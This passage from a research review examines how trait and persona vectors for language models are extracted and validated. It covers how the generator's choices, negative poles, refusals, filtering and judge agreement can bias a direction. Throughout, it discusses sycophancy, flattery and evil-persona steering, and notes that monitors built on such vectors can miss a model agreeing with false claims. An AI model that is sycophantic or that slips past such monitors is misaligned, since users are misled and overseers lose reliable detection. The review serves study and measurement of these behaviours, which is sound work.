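The meaning of the agreement directions is less clear. The model states something false when it agrees sycophantically and something true when it agrees genuinely, so a direction that separates the two could partly represent truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, which is important for anyone who wants to treat the direction as a desire to please.

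### A scale of sycophancy that mostly measures flattery

A dataset by Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, shows how far a generator can move the meaning when it has to produce more and more of a trait. They started with a response that was meant to be neutral, then had a model rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic, giving it the latest version each time. They did the same in the opposite direction. The result was seven levels, from −3 to +3, for each of 25 prompts. A judge then scored seven attributes of every response from 0 to 4. These are the averages for two of them:

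| Level | Overt flattery | Conformity with the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 1.68 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 0.96 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

Flattery rises by an average of 0.854 per level and conformity of belief by 0.150. Conformity falls after the first rewrite, while flattery stays at its maximum. By the last level, the model addresses users as "Dearest Supreme Being". Such a response may be so full of flattery that it expresses no opinion, which would explain the fall in conformity.

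Bohacek and colleagues used these levels to find features of Llama-3.1-8B that track sycophancy. They took candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept those whose average activation never fell from one level to the next as the levels moved either towards sycophancy or away from it. The total activation of the kept features correlated at 0.754 with overt flattery but at only 0.026 with conformity of belief, a lower correlation than random sets of features had. Several of the features respond to long lists of superlatives or to grand titles.

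Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features track sycophancy itself and not surface properties of the text. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of sycophancy as tailoring responses to a user's preferences at the expense of factual accuracy, because the one attribute the features don't track is the closest to that definition.

Two findings soften the criticism. Conformity of belief varied little in the data, which limits how strongly anything could correlate with it. Switching off the selected features also lowered a separate sycophancy score to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for persona vectors. That score is based on emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. But the 0.33 came from the best of ten configurations, tested on 50 scenarios, and the gap is only about two standard errors. The dataset would still be a risky starting point for detecting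 models that give in to false claims.

### When the name and the definition disagree

A trait's name and the description that the generator receives with it may not match. The ten personality traits of Feng and colleagues include some striking cases:

| Name | Main points of the description |
|---|---|
| Careless | Spontaneous, flexible, less concerned with details, comfortable with improvisation |
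| Self-interested | Competitive, sceptical and direct, with a focus on personal goals |
| Consistent | Prefers routine, tradition and proven methods |
| Nervous | Anxious, sensitive to stress, vigilant to threats |

The description of "careless" fits a jazz musician or a good emergency doctor quite well, at least on flexibility and improvisation, but few people would call either of them careless. The vector should make a model adaptable if the generator follows the description, but sloppy if it follows the name.

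The published material for "consistent" follows the description. The positive instruction is to prefer traditional and established methods, and the rubric defines the trait in the same terms. But the meaning still narrows, because the questions include how a company should update its strategy and how a teacher should design a curriculum. The model therefore shows the trait by recommending convention to other people, which is rather different from having a conventional personality.

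"Careless" and "self-interested" seem to have taken their meaning from the trait names rather than the descriptions. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 2.8 out of 100 for carelessness and 7.7 for self-interest. These scores make more sense if the rubrics measured sloppiness and selfishness, since an ordinary chatbot is surely more flexible than 2.8 out of 100, and it is hard to see why safety training would suppress scepticism and directness so strongly. The prompts for these two traits would show which meaning was used.

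The same ambiguity affects a result that Feng and colleagues discuss. Their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of 0.601. This is odd given the descriptions, since someone vigilant and worried about potential problems is unlikely to be relaxed about details. Feng and colleagues suggest that the training text often links anxiety with poor attention or motor control. That explanation fits the everyday meaning of "careless" but not the description they gave.

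There is another possible explanation. Suppose that the negative instructions for both traits lead to much the same composed, orderly answers. Let n, c and a be the parts of the activations specific to nervous, careless and composed answers, with equal lengths and at right angles. Then

nervous vector = n − a

careless vector = c − a

cosine = 1/2

Two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.5 just because their negative poles match, and the measured value is not much higher.

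A steering experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this explanation. Adding the nervous vector with a coefficient of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8, but the carelessness score only from 2.8 to 18.2. If the two vectors are about equally long, this moves the activations 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector with a coefficient of 1, which raised carelessness to 83.8. So what the two vectors share doesn't seem to be what the judge scores as carelessness. It could be a departure from the model's usual composure.

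### The negative pole is part of the definition

The negative examples for evil could show its opposite, its absence, or whatever the model ordinarily does. With e, k and o as the average activations for evil, kind and ordinary answers,

e − k = (e − o) − (k − o)

The contrast between evil and kind answers equals the contrast between evil and ordinary answers minus the difference between kind and ordinary answers. If kindness and evil lie on opposite sides of ordinary behaviour along one line, both contrasts give the same direction. If kindness and evil instead differ from ordinary behaviour by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the cosine between the two contrasts is only 0.71.

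The sycophancy levels of Bohacek and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. Subtracting the average attribute scores at one level from those at another gives the content of each possible contrast:

| Contrast | Flattery | Conformity of belief | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level +3 minus level 0 | +2.80 | −0.60 | −2.40 |
| Level +3 minus level −3 | +4.00 | +0.64 | −0.04 |
| Level 0 minus level −3 | +1.20 | +1.24 | +2.36 |

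The most sycophantic examples agree with the user less than the "neutral" responses do and are much less polite. Compared with the anti-sycophantic responses, they agree more and are about equally polite. The activations may not exactly match these differences in the texts, but a vector extracted with the neutral responses as the negative pole might well push a model away from the agreement that most researchers want to study.

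Part of the problem is that the neutral responses were already sycophantic, averaging 6.04 on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). Ordinary behaviour is a sensible baseline for studying how a model changes, but if the model is sycophantic by default, that baseline already contains some of the trait.

The opposite of a trait is also hard to define. In this dataset, the opposite of sycophancy is rejecting the user. In the prompts of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, it is a man who values intellectual honesty, gives careful feedback and changes his mind when someone persuades him. Vectors based on these two opposites would both be labeled "sycophancy", but the first runs from hostility to flattery and the second from honesty to people-pleasing.

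Karny and colleagues had their generator write opposites for every trait, including hallucination and toxicity. The opposite of hallucinating might be giving accurate answers, admitting ignorance or refusing to answer at all. Their filter kept every negative response with a trait score below 50, so it could not enforce any one of these opposites. An ordinary answer and an exaggerated opposite can get the same score, because 0 means that the trait is absent.

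Using one negative pole for several traits also has a drawback. Izawa and colleagues begin all their "neutral" prompts with "You are a helpful assistant", whether the trait is evil, sycophancy or hallucination. This makes the contrasts easier to compare, but it gives all three vectors a common component, as in the example with nervousness and carelessness. Subtracting any of these vectors from the activations would then also push the model towards helpfulness.

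The choice can also make traits look like opposites. Feng and colleagues report strong negative cosines between opposing traits, such as "inventive" and "consistent", which they take to confirm that the vectors capture real opposites. But their negative instruction for "consistent" tells the model to be innovative and avoid tradition. If the prompts for "inventive" do the reverse, the two vectors come from subtracting nearly the same two averages in opposite orders. The cosine would then be strongly negative even if the model represented inventiveness and conventionality as unrelated traits.

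### Is there a correct direction to drift from?

A broad trait like "evil" or "sycophancy" may not have a true direction, though the argument so far assumes that it does and that the extracted direction misses it. People use the word "evil" for theft, revenge and torture, so a vector that mixes them could match the word's meaning as well as any vector can.

Broad vectors work, which gives this view some support. Vennemeyer and colleagues consider why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating agreement from praise. They cite a 2023 result by Nora Belrose that a difference-of-means vector overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of the concept, even when the labels mix distinct phenomena. Steering with such a vector can then shift several behaviours at once.

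Human ratings also seem to support a common core. Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations with chatbots and rate them on items about sycophancy. The ratings formed three factors, which they call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, plus a general factor that all three share. Across all conversations, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 in one sample of 291 people and 0.49 in another of 295.

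However, much of the correlation between these traits came from how the chatbots were prompted. Some were instructed to be agreeable and flattering, and the others to challenge the user. Putting agreement and flattery in the same instruction makes them correlate in the results. Among conversations with the same kind of chatbot, the correlation falls to about 0.22 in the first sample and 0.27 in the second. These are rough estimates from the published means and standard deviations, and they assume equal numbers of both kinds of chatbot. The traits may still share a common core. A generator that describes every sycophant as both agreeable and flattering would similarly combine the two traits in the extracted vector.

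There may be no single correct direction for a trait, which makes the generator's choices matter more. If "sycophancy" is a mixture of behaviours, the generator largely determines how much of each goes into the direction in an automated pipeline. A rough mixture might be good enough for reducing sycophancy in general, but it is a poor basis for a monitor that should catch a model agreeing with a false medical claim. If praise dominates the direction, the monitor could miss a model that agrees without flattery.

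Pooling several sources still requires a choice about how much weight to give each one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their pooled evil vector from every response that passed the judge's filter. In the description format, 72% of the generated pairs passed, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. If they generated equal numbers of pairs in each format, about 63% of the pooled data came from descriptions. The weights then reflect how readily the target model played the part in each format, which has little to do with how much each kind of evil should count.

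## What happens when a model will not write or act out the trait?

Safety training teaches chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a request for instructions that make an assistant evil can look like one. Refusals can disrupt extraction at two points. The generator might refuse to write the positive instructions, or write mild ones, and the target model might refuse to follow them. There is direct evidence that target models refuse, but hardly any that generators do.

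### Refusal and softening by the generator

No one seems to have published a count of how often generators refuse to write positive instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for Moskvoretskii and colleagues, whose evil character enjoys causing pain. But a researcher whose first generator declined would probably reword the request or switch models, and might not report the refusal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues drafted their evil stories with a Llama model that no longer refuses requests, which suggests that they at least expected an ordinary model might refuse.

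Softening is harder to notice because the generator still returns text in the right format. The nearest evidence comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had leading chatbots play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points whenever a portrayal departed from the character's profile. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious.

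The models often replaced scheming with open hostility. In one scene, two rulers who rely on charm and deception were supposed to test each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. If a generator has the same tendency, its instructions for "evil" might describe an angry bully and leave out the patient manipulator.

The average difference is small, though. Yi and colleagues compute the score as

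S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total of all deductions, M is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. For dialogues of equal length, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains amounts to about one extra point of deductions, the penalty for a single minor inconsistency.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without it. Villains may instead be harder to write, or the judge may be stricter with them. The results for individual traits are also mixed, with portrayals of loyal paragons receiving a slightly higher average penalty (3.43) than those of cruel villains (3.33).

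Playing a manipulator convincingly through a whole scene, as the study required, is also harder than describing one in two sentences, as a generator does. Acting out a description is the target model's job, so the study may be better evidence of how target models respond to an evil instruction than of how generators write one.

### Refusal by the target model

In a transcript from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B declined a prompt to play an evil persona and wrote that true meaning comes from connection, empathy and growth. If a researcher left that response among the positive examples, the average for evil would include a response that promotes kindness.

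For some traits, a target model may produce no positive examples at all. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the persona-vector method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits include 17 for clinicians, such as empathy, 8 for teachers of young children, 9 for AI agents and 19 general ones. Zeng and colleagues labelled each trait by its score out of 100 without steering and by how much the score rose at a steering coefficient of 2.5, averaged over the layers they tested:

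| Label | Score without steering | Average gain | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable examples | 1 | 6, including evil |

gpt-oss-20b refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were no positive examples to average and no direction for evil could be extracted. Qwen3-8B did produce positive examples, and evil was steerable in that model.

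Zeng and colleagues do not report trying other wording, and the word "evil" may not have come from the generator's instructions. Their system prompts open with a fixed sentence, "You are a … assistant", followed by the generated instruction. If the trait's name fills the gap, as seems likely, every positive prompt described the model as an evil assistant, however subtle the instruction that followed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model was responding to the label or to the behaviour it was supposed to adopt.

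Zeng and colleagues later obtained a working evil direction from a modified version of the model, so a trait labeled "intractable" can still have a direction. The label describes the result of one procedure, and it applies both when the model refuses to supply examples and when the extracted vector has little effect. The other five intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b may therefore not involve refusals.

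The boundaries between labels are also rough. Changing the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model, which is a lot when only one trait in one model and six in the other are intractable. Averaging over layers can also hide a vector that works well at only one layer. With five layers, a gain of 40 points at one layer and none at the others averages 8, below the threshold.

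A trait can be classed as natural despite a failed extraction. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points on average, yet Zeng and colleagues class humour as a natural trait. Their rule sets no lower limit on the gain from steering, so a trait with a high starting score can count as natural even when its vector has the opposite of the intended effect. The label therefore doesn't show that something was wrong with the humour vector or with the text the model produced under steering.

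### What the filter keeps

When a target model only sometimes refuses, the pipeline's filter removes most of the refusals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a typical filter, with a cut-off of 50 for both trait score and coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider filtering necessary for a meaningful direction, and the Gemma response shows why, but filtering also determines which forms of the trait remain.

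Suppose that a share qᵢ of the responses come from instructions asking for form i of the trait, and that a share rᵢ of those responses pass the filter. Form i then makes up this share of the positive examples:

qᵢrᵢ / Σ qⱼrⱼ

Suppose the generator's instructions ask equally often for theatrical villainy, petty selfishness and calculated cruelty, and that 80%, 60% and 10% of the responses pass. The positive examples would then be 53% theatrical villainy, 40% petty selfishness and 7% calculated cruelty. Calculated cruelty would hardly affect the average of the positive examples, even though a third of the instructions asked for it. Any difference in pass rates shifts the average toward the forms that pass more often.

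The filter probably favours forms of the trait that the model will produce and the judge can easily recognise. Refusals remove some of the harshest responses, and the threshold of 50 removes some of the mildest. Exaggerated villainy is likely to pass both, as is ordinary selfishness if the judge scores it generously. Testing this inference would require sorting the instructions by the form they ask for and comparing the mix before and after filtering. Yi and colleagues' finding that models often substitute open aggression for manipulation is consistent with it, but they did not extract any vectors.

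Because refusals have low trait scores, the same filter discards them from the positive examples but keeps coherent ones among the negative examples. If 10% of the remaining negative responses are refusals and none of the positive ones are, refusal enters the vector with a weight of −0.1. Adding the vector would then make the model slightly less likely to refuse. Lu and colleagues print a template that has the judge answer "REFUSAL" instead of giving a number, so a researcher can remove refusals from both sides.

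Refusals also leave fewer examples. If only 20 of 100 positive responses remain and the responses are independent, the random error in their average is about 2.2 times as large as with all 100. Karny and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample may have made their vectors for safety-relevant traits less faithful, even though they filtered out the refusals.

Karny and colleagues' results give little support to refusals as an explanation for the weak hallucination result. They had Claude Haiku write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, then checked how well the vectors tracked the requested level. The level explained 34% of the variance in the scores for hallucination and about 56% for sycophancy. For toxicity, the trait most likely to provoke refusals, it explained at least 73%. The researchers don't give refusal rates for each trait, so refusals could still have worsened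 the results somewhat. Their other explanation, that hallucination is hard to elicit reliably, seems more convincing.

A low pass rate doesn't necessarily produce a weak vector, either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many stages of pretraining and found that those from stages with low pass rates could steer as strongly as later ones. In Apertus-8B, few humorous responses passed until late in training, but the humour vectors worked fairly well. These were base models, though, and their early failures probably reflected a lack of skill. In that case the filter may remove bad attempts at every form of a trait, whereas refusals are more likely to remove particular forms.

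### Rules for keeping a whole trait

Some studies also set a minimum for the trait as a whole. Lu and colleagues kept a trait if at least ten "system prompt pairs" differed by 50 points or more in their trait scores. Each trait had only five pairs of instructions, so they presumably counted pairs of responses to the same question. Each trait would have 1,200 such pairs, so it could qualify with less than 1% of them.

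Nearly every trait qualified. The final analysis had 240 components for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and 239 for Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that at most one trait dropped out. The list includes unpleasant traits such as callous, bitter and arrogant, so these models evidently acted them out at least occasionally, but the rule is too lenient to show that they did so often. Lu and colleagues also do not say whether the averages used only the pairs that met the threshold. If they used every response, a trait could qualify on ten good pairs and still have a vector computed mostly from refusals and half-hearted attempts.

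For roles such as "robot" or "ghost", Lu and colleagues sorted responses more carefully. Their judge separated refusals, statements that the model cannot be the role, responses from an AI assistant with some of the role's attributes, and full performances. They computed separate vectors for partial and full performances, for each kind with at least ten responses. For "evil", a single cutoff at 50 averages mildly selfish advice from an assistant with open cruelty from a character. A similar split would show whether the two lead to the same direction.

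### Why did "self-interested" reach only 20.8?

It is hard to identify the cause of a weak result, such as the one for the "self-interested" vector in Feng and colleagues' study. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses steered with a coefficient of 2 at only 20.8 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same responses 21.1 and 20.5, so the result does not depend on one judge.

In Feng and colleagues' account, the vector is sound but safety training makes the target model resistant to it. Perhaps later layers counteract the change, or the model detects the shift in its answer and returns to its usual behaviour. Alternatively, the model may never have supplied good examples. If it answered the self-interested instructions with mild or considerate advice, the positive and negative averages would be close together and the vector would be short.

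A short vector matters here because Feng and colleagues add αv without first rescaling v to a standard length. Let c be the change in activations that would produce a strongly self-interested answer. If the examples show the trait at only a quarter of that strength, then

v = 0.25c

2v = 0.5c

and even the highest coefficient moves the model only halfway. The low score would then reflect the examples and the choice of scale, with no resistance during steering. If Feng and colleagues applied the usual filter, however, every surviving positive example scored above 50, more than twice the average that steering achieved. In that case, the problem would more likely be that the examples were few or unrepresentative than that they were mild.

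Feng and colleagues' second piece of evidence for resistance comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The steered model complied with 25.9% of them, compared with 25.3% without steering. They take this as a sign that safety training blocked both the trait and the harm that might have followed from it. But the rate would also stay almost the same if the vector barely changed the model.

Other evidence makes a general resistance to antisocial traits less likely. When Zeng and colleagues steered the same target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards evil to check their judge, the evil scores responded. In LLaMA-3-8B, Feng and colleagues' own vector for the same pole of agreeableness, which they call "antagonistic", scored 4.75 out of 5. They say that such traits are hard to bring out by prompting, but a simple prompt also scored 4.75 in the same test. LLaMA-3-8B evidently acted out antagonism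 readily, so good positive examples should have been easy to obtain. The comparison between studies is still imperfect, because the trait's name, the questions and the judge differed as well as the target model.

The test may partly explain the weak result for self-interest. Feng and colleagues also had three human experts rate 20 responses per trait on a scale from 1 to 5, using different questions but the same four steering coefficients. The experts' ratings averaged 2.38 for "self-interested" and 2.22 for "careless". On the original questions, the averages over those coefficients were 11.5 and 45.9 out of 100. Self-interest therefore scored far below carelessness on the original questions but slightly above it in the human study. The human study used only five questions per trait, so this reversal could be chance. It could also mean that the generator's original questions gave the model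 few opportunities to be selfish, or that its rubric required a more extreme form of the trait than the definition did.

Scoring the target model's answers to the positive instructions, before any filtering or steering, would help to separate these explanations. High scores would make weak examples less likely and suggest resistance or a badly scaled vector. Rescaling the vector to the length of the one for "careless" could then distinguish those two. Low scores would suggest weak examples or an overly strict rubric, and people could read the answers to find out which.

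## Do the usual tests reveal a biased direction?

The usual tests can detect a weak or unstable direction, but they are much worse at detecting a strong, stable direction that represents the wrong concept. The same model often writes both the contrastive prompts and the tests, so it may misrepresent the trait in both.

### How a misreading can pass

In the study by Feng and colleagues, the published questions for the trait "consistent" mostly ask for advice to give other people. Claude's rubric gives higher scores for a preference for established methods. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 raised the average score from 51.1 to 79.5.

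Suppose this vector makes the model recommend convention to other people but doesn't affect whether the model keeps to a routine of its own. The score would rise just as much, since the published questions give the model no chance to show a routine. The result is real, but a researcher can't use it to determine which of the two behaviours the vector represents.

Held-out questions guard against a vector that works only on the twenty extraction questions. But one generator wrote all forty questions in a single reply, so a gap in the first twenty is likely to recur in the rest. Izawa and colleagues hold out even less, because they combine 20 new questions with what appear to be the same five pairs of instructions that produced the vector. They also took the prompts for four of their six personas from the public files of Chen and colleagues. Success with those prompts in a second study is good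 evidence that the method works, but it isn't an independent check on how the prompts define "evil".

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what its name says. Let T be how strongly a response shows the named trait, and R how strongly it shows what the rubric describes. Two judges give the scores

S₁ = R + e₁, S₂ = R + e₂

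where the errors have equal variance and are independent of each other, of R and of T. Then

corr(S₁, S₂) = var(R) / (var(R) + var(e))

corr(S₁, T) = corr(R, T) × √corr(S₁, S₂)

The first formula does not include the trait T, so agreement between the judges does not measure how well the rubric matches the trait. If the judges correlate at 0.95 but the rubric correlates with the trait at only 0.5, each judge's scores correlate with the trait at 0.49. Perfect judges would raise that to 0.5.

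Vectors can also be extracted reliably yet fail to steer a model toward the concept they are named for. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor, 30 times each. In Llama-3.1-8B, with enough randomness in sampling to vary the answers, the average cosine between two extractions of the same role was between 0.907 and 0.969, and every extraction was closest to its own role's average. Yet steering with these vectors at the same sampling settings had no detectable effect on how often the model answered in role. Steering raised that rate only when the model always chose the most likely next token, by 7.0 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the vectors were about as stable, the gain reached 22.8 points.

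Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not find out why the role vectors failed in Llama, but a vector for answering in French also failed there and worked in Qwen. The stability result shows only that chance variation in the answers hardly matters, because all 30 extractions for a role used the same role description and the same 90 questions. Another writer's description of a mergers lawyer might still give a different vector.

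### What agreement between judges adds

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same steered responses. Across ten traits and four steering coefficients, the three average scores never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. This rules out the possibility that a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini explains the results. Feng and colleagues call their findings "robust and objective", but all three judges followed the same protocol, so a mistake in the rubric would affect all of them.

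Three judges are also worth fewer than three independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in cases with a trusted answer. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

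3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. These judges were choosing between answers, so the amount of shared error may not be exactly the same when judges score a trait.

In a study closer to this problem, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave four judges identical rubrics and compared their verdicts with human ratings on seven datasets with graded scales. The judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on chatbot replies was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. For essays by language learners, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18. The human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions, while the judges read the researchers' own versions of the rubrics. This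 difference in wording may explain some of the gap, although noisy human ratings could also produce it.

### What human raters add

In Feng and colleagues' human study, three experts rated responses from 1 to 5 without knowing how strongly each had been steered. Across the ten traits, the correlation between the experts' average rating and the model's rating averaged 0.91 for both GPT-4.1-mini (range 0.88 to 0.94) and Claude (range 0.87 to 0.94). The mean score was 3.28 for each model and 3.29 for the experts.

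So the models are good substitutes for these experts on this task. But the experts and the models both rated how evident a trait was, using a shared scoring guide that names the trait's Big Five dimension. The main steering results relied on different questions and on 0-to-100 rubrics that the generator wrote, so the human study did not test those rubrics.

The correlations also depend on the mix of responses. Each trait's sample runs from responses steered away from the trait to responses steered strongly towards it, which are easy to tell apart. Suppose that the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 and a judge's errors one of 0.59. The correlation is

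1.3 / √(1.3² + 0.59²) ≈ 0.91

If the true ratings of responses with the same steering coefficient had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same judge's correlation with them would be about 0.65. These standard deviations are invented, but mixing in easy cases generally raises the correlation.

Other human checks have similar limits. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that one annotator agreed with a judge model's labels in 94% of cases, but the researchers had told the annotator to follow the judge's label definitions exactly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 91% agreement between people and their judge, but they used only responses that the judge had scored below 20 or above 70. This excludes the responses near 50, where filtering determines which examples shape the vector. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues deliberately tested a boundary,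 using 50 pairs of answers that their judge had placed on either side of the line between partly and fully in role. One of the researchers agreed with the judge 77.6% of the time.

### A vector and its test from one generator

Claude Haiku wrote both the extraction prompts and the five-level test prompts for Karny and colleagues. A test prompt's score was how far the target model's activation at the end of the prompt lay along the vector. The requested level explained these shares of the variance in the scores:

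| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Karny and colleagues say that these relationships validate their method. The high values show that the vectors capture something graded in Haiku's prompts. But if Haiku expresses more empathy by adding words like "compassion" in both sets of prompts, a vector that responds to those words would also score well. The test doesn't use the chatbot's replies. Karny and colleagues also picked the layer with the highest average R² on these same prompts, which inflates the values somewhat. The low value for hallucination is informative because the test was so favourable. The vector tracked the trait poorly even in prompts written by the model that had helped to create it.

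Karny and colleagues then treated the scores as correct when judging other people's chatbots. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Their predictions differed from the vector scores on eleven of the fifteen traits that could be analysed, and Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots. They may be right, but Haiku's most extreme prompts set the ends of the scale, and shorter prompts got larger scores even when the content was equivalent. A long, careful prompt could therefore get a low empathy score because of its length. Ratings of what the chatbots wrote would show whether the users or the scores were wrong.

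### Generated and real conversations

Checkervarty's experiment with probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others also had versions that used conversations from existing datasets. These show how much a generated test can flatter a probe. The "real" training samples came from the same sources as the evaluation sets but had no conversations in common with them. These are median AUROCs:

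| Concept | Trained and tested on generated samples | Trained on generated samples, tested on evaluation sets | Trained and tested on real samples | Trained on real samples, tested on evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Harm | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The first two columns describe the same probes. The high-stakes probes put 2% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order on generated conversations and 20% on the evaluation sets. Someone with only generated data would have thought a high-stakes probe generalizes almost perfectly from one kind of conversation to another.

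Replacing generated training data with real samples made less difference than replacing the generated tests. Training on real samples improved performance on the evaluation sets by 0.07 for high-stakes situations and 0.01 for harm, but reduced it by 0.03 for instruction following. The generated tests overstated performance by 0.13 to 0.18. However, they ranked the three concepts in the right order, so they are still useful for predicting which concept will be hardest.

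A generator's habits of phrasing may not fully explain why the test makes a direction look better than it is. Generated conversations may also be clearer cases, with an obviously harmful villain or an obviously urgent emergency, which would also make the test too easy.

Generated training data does worse than real samples of the kind of conversation being tested. Checkervarty fitted learning curves to estimate the AUROC that each would approach with more data. The estimates were 0.99 to 1.00 for the real samples. For samples that a generator had written to match them, the estimates were 0.96 for harm, 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.84 for instruction following. More generated examples of the same sort would therefore not close the gap, although the estimates for generated data involve some extrapolation from training sets of at most 80 examples.

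The near-perfect results with real samples also make the probes look better than they are. In one of the instruction-following sets, every negative reply is a templated refusal, and a probe trained on real samples of this kind performed close to chance on the other five kinds. It had probably learned to recognise refusals, which was enough to do well on this test.

### What different tests can rule out

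A direction can pass one test because of an error that another test would expose:

| Test | What it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the extraction with the same prompts | Chance variation in the target model's answers | Anything in the prompts |
| Held-out questions from the same generator | A vector that works only on the extraction questions | A misreading common to both sets of questions |
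| More judges, or people, with the same rubric | One judge's quirks | The rubric |
| A random vector of the same length | An effect that any push of that size would have | A specific effect with the wrong meaning |
| Rubrics for other traits | A general change in style or fluency | A misreading that resembles none of those traits |
| Good and bad replies to the same prompt | A probe that relies on topic | Tone, length or wording of the replies |
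| Questions and labels from an outside source | Reliance on habits peculiar to the generator | Errors and gaps in the outside source |

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used several of these controls with Qwen. Their role vectors raised the share of answers fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while random vectors had no detectable effect. The gain on the intended role's rubric was 24.7 points larger than the average gain on the other five. A judge that was not told the intended role picked it out of six for 36.9% of steered answers and 17.0% of unsteered ones. A general change in style is therefore unlikely to explain these results. But the judge was given the same rubrics when identifying roles, so a caricature of a law professor could pass these tests if it appeared in both the role description and the rubric.

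It is usually easier to show that two measures of a trait agree than to show that they distinguish it from other traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used a standard method from psychology to measure six facets of personality in several ways, in models that play users with set personalities. In 99% of 360 tests, two ways of measuring the same facet agreed better than chance. In only 68% was that agreement also stronger than the correlations between different facets, both when those were measured in different ways and when they were measured in the same way. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to separate. A vector for one of these two facets could easily pass a test for the other, though the study did not extract directions.

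The hard negatives that Wu and colleagues put in AxBench's test data prevent a probe from scoring perfectly by detecting only GPT-4o-mini's style. Such a probe could perfectly separate the positives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, from the ordinary negatives, which Gemma wrote. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so on these the probe would do no better than chance. With equal numbers of both kinds of negative, its AUROC would fall to 0.75. However, the hard negatives use related words in another sense, so they would not expose a probe that had learned too narrow a version of the concept.

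Outside tests can show whether a direction badly misrepresents a trait. Feng and colleagues' vectors scored at least 4.46 out of 5 for each of the ten personality poles on PersonalityBench, which comes from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024). Human reviewers checked a sample of the benchmark's questions to see whether they would draw different answers from people with opposite traits. The vector for "outgoing" scored 4.80. If Claude had badly misread the word, the vector should have done poorly, because Claude had no part in writing the questions or the scoring guide. This is good evidence against a gross misreading, but the scores are too close to the maximum to reveal a subtle one.

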